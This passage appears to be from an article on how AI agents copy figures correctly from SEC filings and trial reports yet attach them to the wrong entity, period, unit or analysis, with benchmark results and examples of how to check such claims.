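| Binding | Does the number refer to what the answer claims? | Fail, because the row covers one firm and the answer names the group |
| Support | Is the source a current primary filing that backs both the number and its meaning? | Fail, because the row doesn't give a group holding |

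Comparing 256 with an answer key would also show that it was wrong, but not why. An operator who thought the agent had miscopied a number would try to fix its copying, but the agent needed to find two more filings and add up the holdings.

### What the agents got wrong

Of the 540 questions, 220 concern holdings on Form 13F, and 200 concern deferred pay, which companies owe executives but will pay later. The other 120 concern debt, earnings per share and fourth-quarter results in 10-Ks and 10-Qs. The agents used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model wrote search queries, copied the lines it needed, chose any formulas and wrote a short report with citations, while the harness did the searching and arithmetic.

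Zhu and colleagues call a claim that passes on value but fails on binding "right number, wrong account". Here are some examples from the test:

| What the agent reported | What the number really was |
|---|---|
| $7,832 million as the part of Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year, at the end of fiscal 2026 | The figure from a first-quarter report; the year-end figure was $9,227 million |
| $0.54 million of deferred pay at JPMorgan | $542, from a column in dollars that the agent read as thousands |
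| A rise of $243.54 million in Jefferies' largest holding | The rise in its Alphabet holding; its largest was an S&P 500 fund, which rose by $70.7 million |

Checking answers against a key can also miss these errors. One agent copied the 50% limit in Apple's deferred-pay plan from the 2024 proxy statement when the question was about 2022. The limit was the same in both years, so the answer matched the key. Of the 374 wrong-account claims that could be compared with a numerical answer, 37 matched it.

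The value check allows differences in scale by design, so "$0.54 million" passes it but fails the unit check. The table shows the share of scored claims that passed each check.

| Filing | Agent | Value | Binding | Right number, wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | Claude | 98.5% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| | GPT | 99.6% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| | DeepSeek | 91.6% | 92.5% | 5.4% |
| Deferred pay | Claude | 100.0% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
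| | GPT | 99.1% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| | DeepSeek | 98.4% | 93.7% | 6.2% |
| Form 13F | Claude | 97.9% | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| | GPT | 97.7% | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| | DeepSeek | 92.9% | 65.4% | 34.3% |
| All | Claude | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| | GPT | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| | DeepSeek | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

The last column has to come from the individual claims, because the two pass rates don't determine it. If 90 of 100 claims pass each check, the same ten may fail both, or ten may fail on value and a different ten on binding. With $V_i$ and $B_i$ equal to 1 when claim $i$ passes on value and on binding, and 0 otherwise, the rate over $N$ scored claims is

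$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i(1-B_i)$$

The published figures imply that 313 of the 314 Form 13F claims with a wrong binding had passed the value check, so checking the copied digits would have caught only one of them.

Correctly copied figures that referred to the wrong thing made up 81.8% of Claude's failing claims, 77.2% of GPT's and 67.5% of DeepSeek's. Claude's share is the highest because it made few other mistakes, but DeepSeek made this error more than twice as often as Claude overall. These shares include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Excluding claims that failed only because a correctly computed result differed from the reference answer lowers the shares to 72%, 62% and 54%.

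Some of these errors are true statements that don't answer the question. When asked how much of ExxonMobil's debt was due within a year, GPT correctly reported $4.89 billion "of long-term debt due within one year". But the question was about all debt due within a year, which was $4.955 billion because it also included $63 million of bank loans. A careful reader could tell from the wording that the figure covers only long-term debt, but that wording is lost if an analyst pastes just the number into a spreadsheet.

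### Holdings of a group

Affiliated managers can report their holdings in one Form 13F or in several. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) gives the example of a bank holding company that files for itself and its trust subsidiary. The company assigns the subsidiary a number on the summary page and enters that number in Column 7 beside the shares the two manage together. To find a group's total, an agent has to use these numbers to determine which rows belong to the group.

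All three agents did badly on group holdings. Between 41.9% and 48.5% of their claims about these holdings passed the binding check, compared with 87.8–100% for a single filer's position on the same form. About 91% of the group claims passed on value. Group questions made up 11% of the test but produced 172 of the 394 wrong-account claims, and half of those 172 gave one filer's own position instead of the group's. Claude reported 23,240,649 Broadcom shares as Prudential's group holding, but Jennison Associates alone held that many, and the group held 28,526,203.

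In 24 of the 60 group questions, no affiliate's shares counted, so the filer's own holding was the right answer. An agent that ignored affiliates would have been right 40% of the time. The comparison with the agents' pass rates is rough, because those count claims rather than questions, but it suggests that the agents rarely added up a group's holdings.

The questions draw on only nine groups. When Zhu and colleagues allowed for this, the plausible range for Claude's pass rate was 29% to 68%. Group totals are fairly clearly harder than single positions, but it is unclear how much harder they are.

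An agent can also misread amendments to Form 13F. An amendment marked as a restatement replaces the whole original filing, while one that adds new holdings lists only the additions. An agent that reads only the latest amendment may therefore see nearly all of a manager's portfolio or only a few holdings missing from the original filing.

In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on questions about company filings. Accuracy was 18.6% lower on questions about one company over several years than on questions about a single document, and 14.35% lower on comparisons between companies. They link the drop partly to models mixing up years and companies. Questions that need several documents are also harder in other ways, so these mix-ups can't explain all of it.

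### From thousands of dollars to dollars

The SEC (2022) changed how managers report the value of their holdings on Form 13F, starting on 3 January 2023. Before then, managers rounded each value to the nearest thousand dollars and left off the last three zeros. They now report it to the nearest dollar. A holding worth $500,000 would appear as 500 in an old filing and 500,000 in a new one, so an agent that compared the two without converting them would report a thousandfold rise.

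The unit depends on when the manager filed the report, not on the quarter it covers. Reports for the last quarter of 2022 are in dollars if the manager filed them on or after 3 January 2023. Amendments filed since then to reports for earlier quarters are also in dollars, so an original report and its amendment can use different units for the same quarter. SEC's *EDGAR Release 22.4.1* records that the "value" field changed from thousands to the nearest dollar, but the field kept its name, so a program can't detect the change from the name alone.

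The SEC staff's guidance is inconsistent about the unit: one answer in its list of questions explains the change to dollars, but another, about amendments, still describes the total as "in thousands". An agent that retrieved only the second answer could cite the SEC for the wrong unit.

Managers may have made the same mistake. For 13 combinations of manager and quarter in *NumTrace*, the unit required by the rule doesn't fit the share prices implied by the filing. The reference answers still follow the rule, so some may be wrong by a factor of 1,000. A program can test for this by dividing a holding's value by the number of shares and comparing the result with the market price on that date.

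The agents handled the change better than they handled groups. On questions that compared holdings from before and after the change, 92.7% of Claude's claims, 97.8% of GPT's and 79.3% of DeepSeek's linked the figure to what it actually refers to.

### How reliable the binding scores are

The program that scored the claims was a large source of error. When Zhu and colleagues first checked its verdicts on Claude's answers, they found that 172 of 224 sampled failures were scoring errors. For example, the program had incorrectly parsed time periods written in ordinary prose and counted refusals as missing answers. After they fixed 18 kinds of scoring error, Claude's binding pass rate rose from 70.8% to 93.8% with no change to its answers.

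A financial analyst compared 360 claims with the original filings and judged that about a fifth of the claims the scorer had failed on binding were correct, and about 5% of those it had passed were wrong. After adjustment for how the sample was drawn, the binding pass rate based on the analyst's verdicts was 88.0%, close to the scorer's 90.6%. However, the scorer passed too many group claims. The analyst rejected 11 of the 14 sampled group claims that it had passed and accepted only one of the 59 it had failed.

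Whether a figure refers to the right thing can also depend on convention. The reference answers follow 216 written rules, 194 of which are the researchers' own choices. For nine of the 12 questions on long-term debt, the answers include debt due within a year, although the XBRL tag's definition doesn't specify this. A programmer working only from the written rules reproduced 443 of 444 sampled answers, so the rules are clear, but another careful analyst might have chosen different ones.

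The agents were also limited to six searches per question, each returning five passages, and they couldn't browse or open a whole filing. In a separate trial with standard queries, the same number of searches found all the necessary passages for 57% of the questions, but for only 10% of those about a manager's three largest holdings. Some wrong-account errors on Form 13F therefore probably occurred because the agent hadn't found a document it needed. An agent that could follow the links between filings might do much better, though it should still say when it has found only one firm's holding. Claude and GPT declined to provide about 17–18% of the requested items, while DeepSeek declined 3%.

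The scores leave out many claims, mostly because the cited document contained no number the scorer could identify. This removed 37% of Claude's claims, 21% of DeepSeek's and 4% of GPT's, so the pass rates don't justify ranking the three.

The tests also do not show that the agents relied on the filings, because a model could recall a figure from memory and then pass all three checks by quoting the right rows.

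### The same error in trial results

A hazard ratio also needs a binding. In the note on the drug company, 0.71 refers to a particular outcome (the trial's endpoint), group of patients, length of follow-up and comparison between treatments. A note could copy it correctly and get any of these wrong:

| | What 0.71 refers to | What the note might claim |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | First admission for heart failure | Death from any cause |
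| Population | Patients with severe heart failure | All patients in the trial |
| Follow-up | The main analysis at three years | A later analysis at five years |
| Trial arm | The higher dose against placebo | The lower dose against placebo |

All four could come from one article's results table, so the citation and the digits would be right each time. A reviewer would catch the mistake only by comparing the full claim with the table's row and column headings.

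Articles about the same trial can cover different populations and follow-up periods. WOSCOPS tested the cholesterol drug pravastatin in men, and its main result was published in 1995. A 2017 article on the trial concerned men with very high LDL cholesterol and added 20 years of observational follow-up. A model that searches for "WOSCOPS" could find both articles and attach a number from one to a claim about the other.

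*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of whether models notice such mismatches. One claim was about the drug olaparib as maintenance treatment after first chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, but the added evidence was a positive result in patients who had relapsed. GPT-5.5 correctly left the result out of its judgment in all five runs, and did the same for two other claims, about melanoma and atrial fibrillation.

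That is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen short passages in which the mismatch was the main difference, and picking the right hazard ratio from a table of 20 is a different task. There seems to be no clinical equivalent of *NumTrace* that scores a trial figure's digits and binding separately.

### Several papers from one trial

A large trial can produce a main report, subgroup analyses, safety papers and long-term follow-ups. If a note cites three articles about TAMARACK-2 as three studies that support the 0.71, each citation may be correct, but there is only one study. This is an error of scope, because the reader mistakes a count of articles for a count of trials.

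Krishna and colleagues tested whether models avoid this mistake. They built 14 sets of passages, each around one medical claim, and gave them to GPT-5.5 and four small open models. Five of the sets mainly tested whether the models could tell if two articles came from the same trial. For instance, the claim that erenumab reduces migraine came with the main report of the STRIVE trial. The model might then receive a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

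The models did two tasks in separate runs. In the recognition task, they saw both extra articles and had to pick the independent one, five times in each order. In the aggregation task, they saw the main report with one extra article, judged how well the evidence supported the claim, and marked whether the extra article independently corroborated it.

On the first three of these sets, GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all 30 recognition runs. But in the aggregation task, it marked the second article from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 runs. It treated exact repeats and empty additions correctly in all 45 control runs across nine sets, so it wasn't counting everything as new.

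| Model | Sets with perfect recognition | Of those, sets where it double-counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 with usable answers |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0 of 3 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 3 | – |

The researchers interpret this as a failure to apply something the models can recognise. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.5 is that it may have taken "independent" to mean a separate publication. The aggregation prompt didn't include the recognition prompt's rule that a follow-up or subgroup paper from the same trial isn't independent.

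The results of an attempted fix fit this explanation. On the two remaining sets, the researchers added identifiers for each study and an instruction to group articles by trial before judging them. GPT-5.5 had double-counted in four runs in five, but with these additions it never did so on either set, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Ministral also stopped double-counting on the one set where it gave usable answers. But Qwen and Gemma double-counted in every run even with the instruction, so a definition alone won't fix every model.

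These numbers are small, and repeating the same input five times tests a model's consistency but doesn't measure how often it would double-count in ordinary work. The researchers also didn't score the many answers that the four open models returned in the wrong format.

A program can group articles by NCT number before the model sees them and state how many trials there are, so an operator doesn't have to rely on the model for this. Some articles and older trials have no NCT number. For those, Krishna and colleagues mention Aggregator, a tool that uses PubMed data to group articles that probably come from the same trial.

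### Earnings releases that differ from the filed report

Many companies announce their quarterly earnings before they file the 10-Q or 10-K. A figure may change between the two dates as the company learns something new, settles an accounting estimate or finishes its audit. If the figure changes, an agent that copies it from the announcement will cite a real source for an outdated number.

Hills, Kubic and Sterin (2025), in *Do Managers Transparently Disclose Earnings Announcement Revisions?*, examined more than 1,350 revisions from 2004 to 2021, counting only changes of at least $1 million and one cent per share. The median change was 9 cents per share and the average was 43 cents, and 73.9% of the changes lowered earnings. Thousands of companies report every quarter, so these revisions probably affect well under 1% of all results, but the errors are large when they happen.

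In 53% of the cases, the company corrected the figure in its 10-K or 10-Q without filing an amended 8-K, so the original release stayed on EDGAR with no notice of the correction. SEC staff told the researchers that they knew of no specific SEC guidance on correcting these releases.

Adjusted profit figures are even harder to check. Companies that gave one in the release were less likely to file an amendment, and the 10-K or 10-Q usually leaves such figures out. Investors then can't tell whether the adjusted figure has changed, as Hills and colleagues point out, and neither can an agent that searches the filings.

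New York Community Bancorp's results for the fourth quarter of 2023 show how far the two figures can differ. On 31 January 2024, the bank announced a net loss of $252 million (New York Community Bancorp, 2024). By March, it had taken a $2.4 billion charge, which Fortune (2024) reported was for goodwill from past deals. Goodwill is the part of a takeover price that exceeds the value of the acquired company's identifiable net assets. An assessment completed on 23 February found that goodwill from deals in 2007 and earlier was worth nothing at the end of December. According to Zacks, the charge raised the quarter's loss to $2.7 billion, more than ten times the first figure.

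New York Community Bancorp filed an amended 8-K with a note at the top that mentions the goodwill charge, but the January release is still on its website, under a headline about record results. An agent could copy $252 million from that release, and the figure would pass both a source check and a log check. It would still be wrong if the agent called it the quarter's loss rather than the loss announced on 31 January.

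To catch outdated figures, a checker has to look for later documents as well as the cited one. *NumTrace* does this in its support check, which fails a source that a newer version has replaced. In one case, an agent cited an old Coca-Cola plan that let executives defer 100% of their pay, but the proxy statement for the year in question gave the limit as 95%. For earnings, a simple rule would be to take the figure from the 10-Q or 10-K once that has been filed, and to label it preliminary until then.

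### Trial announcements that differ from the article

Companies often announce a trial's main result months before a journal publishes it. The announcement may use an earlier data cut-off, or count events that an independent committee hasn't yet reviewed. It may also lead with the endpoint or patient group that has the most favorable result. Suppose the company behind TAMARACK-2 announced a hazard ratio of 0.68 after 400 events, and the article reported 0.71 after 520. Both figures are correct, but they come from different analyses.

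An agent that cites the announcement for "the published result" has copied 0.68 correctly but misidentified what it refers to. A checker that opens only the announcement will miss the error. To catch it, the checker would have to search PubMed for the trial's NCT number and see whether an article has since appeared.

The agent can't automatically replace an older figure with the newest one, because the newest isn't always the one a reader wants. A doctor may prefer the longest follow-up, while an analyst studying how the share price reacted needs the number investors saw that day. The agent should therefore give the data cut-off date or the number of events with the hazard ratio, so the reader can tell which analysis it came from.
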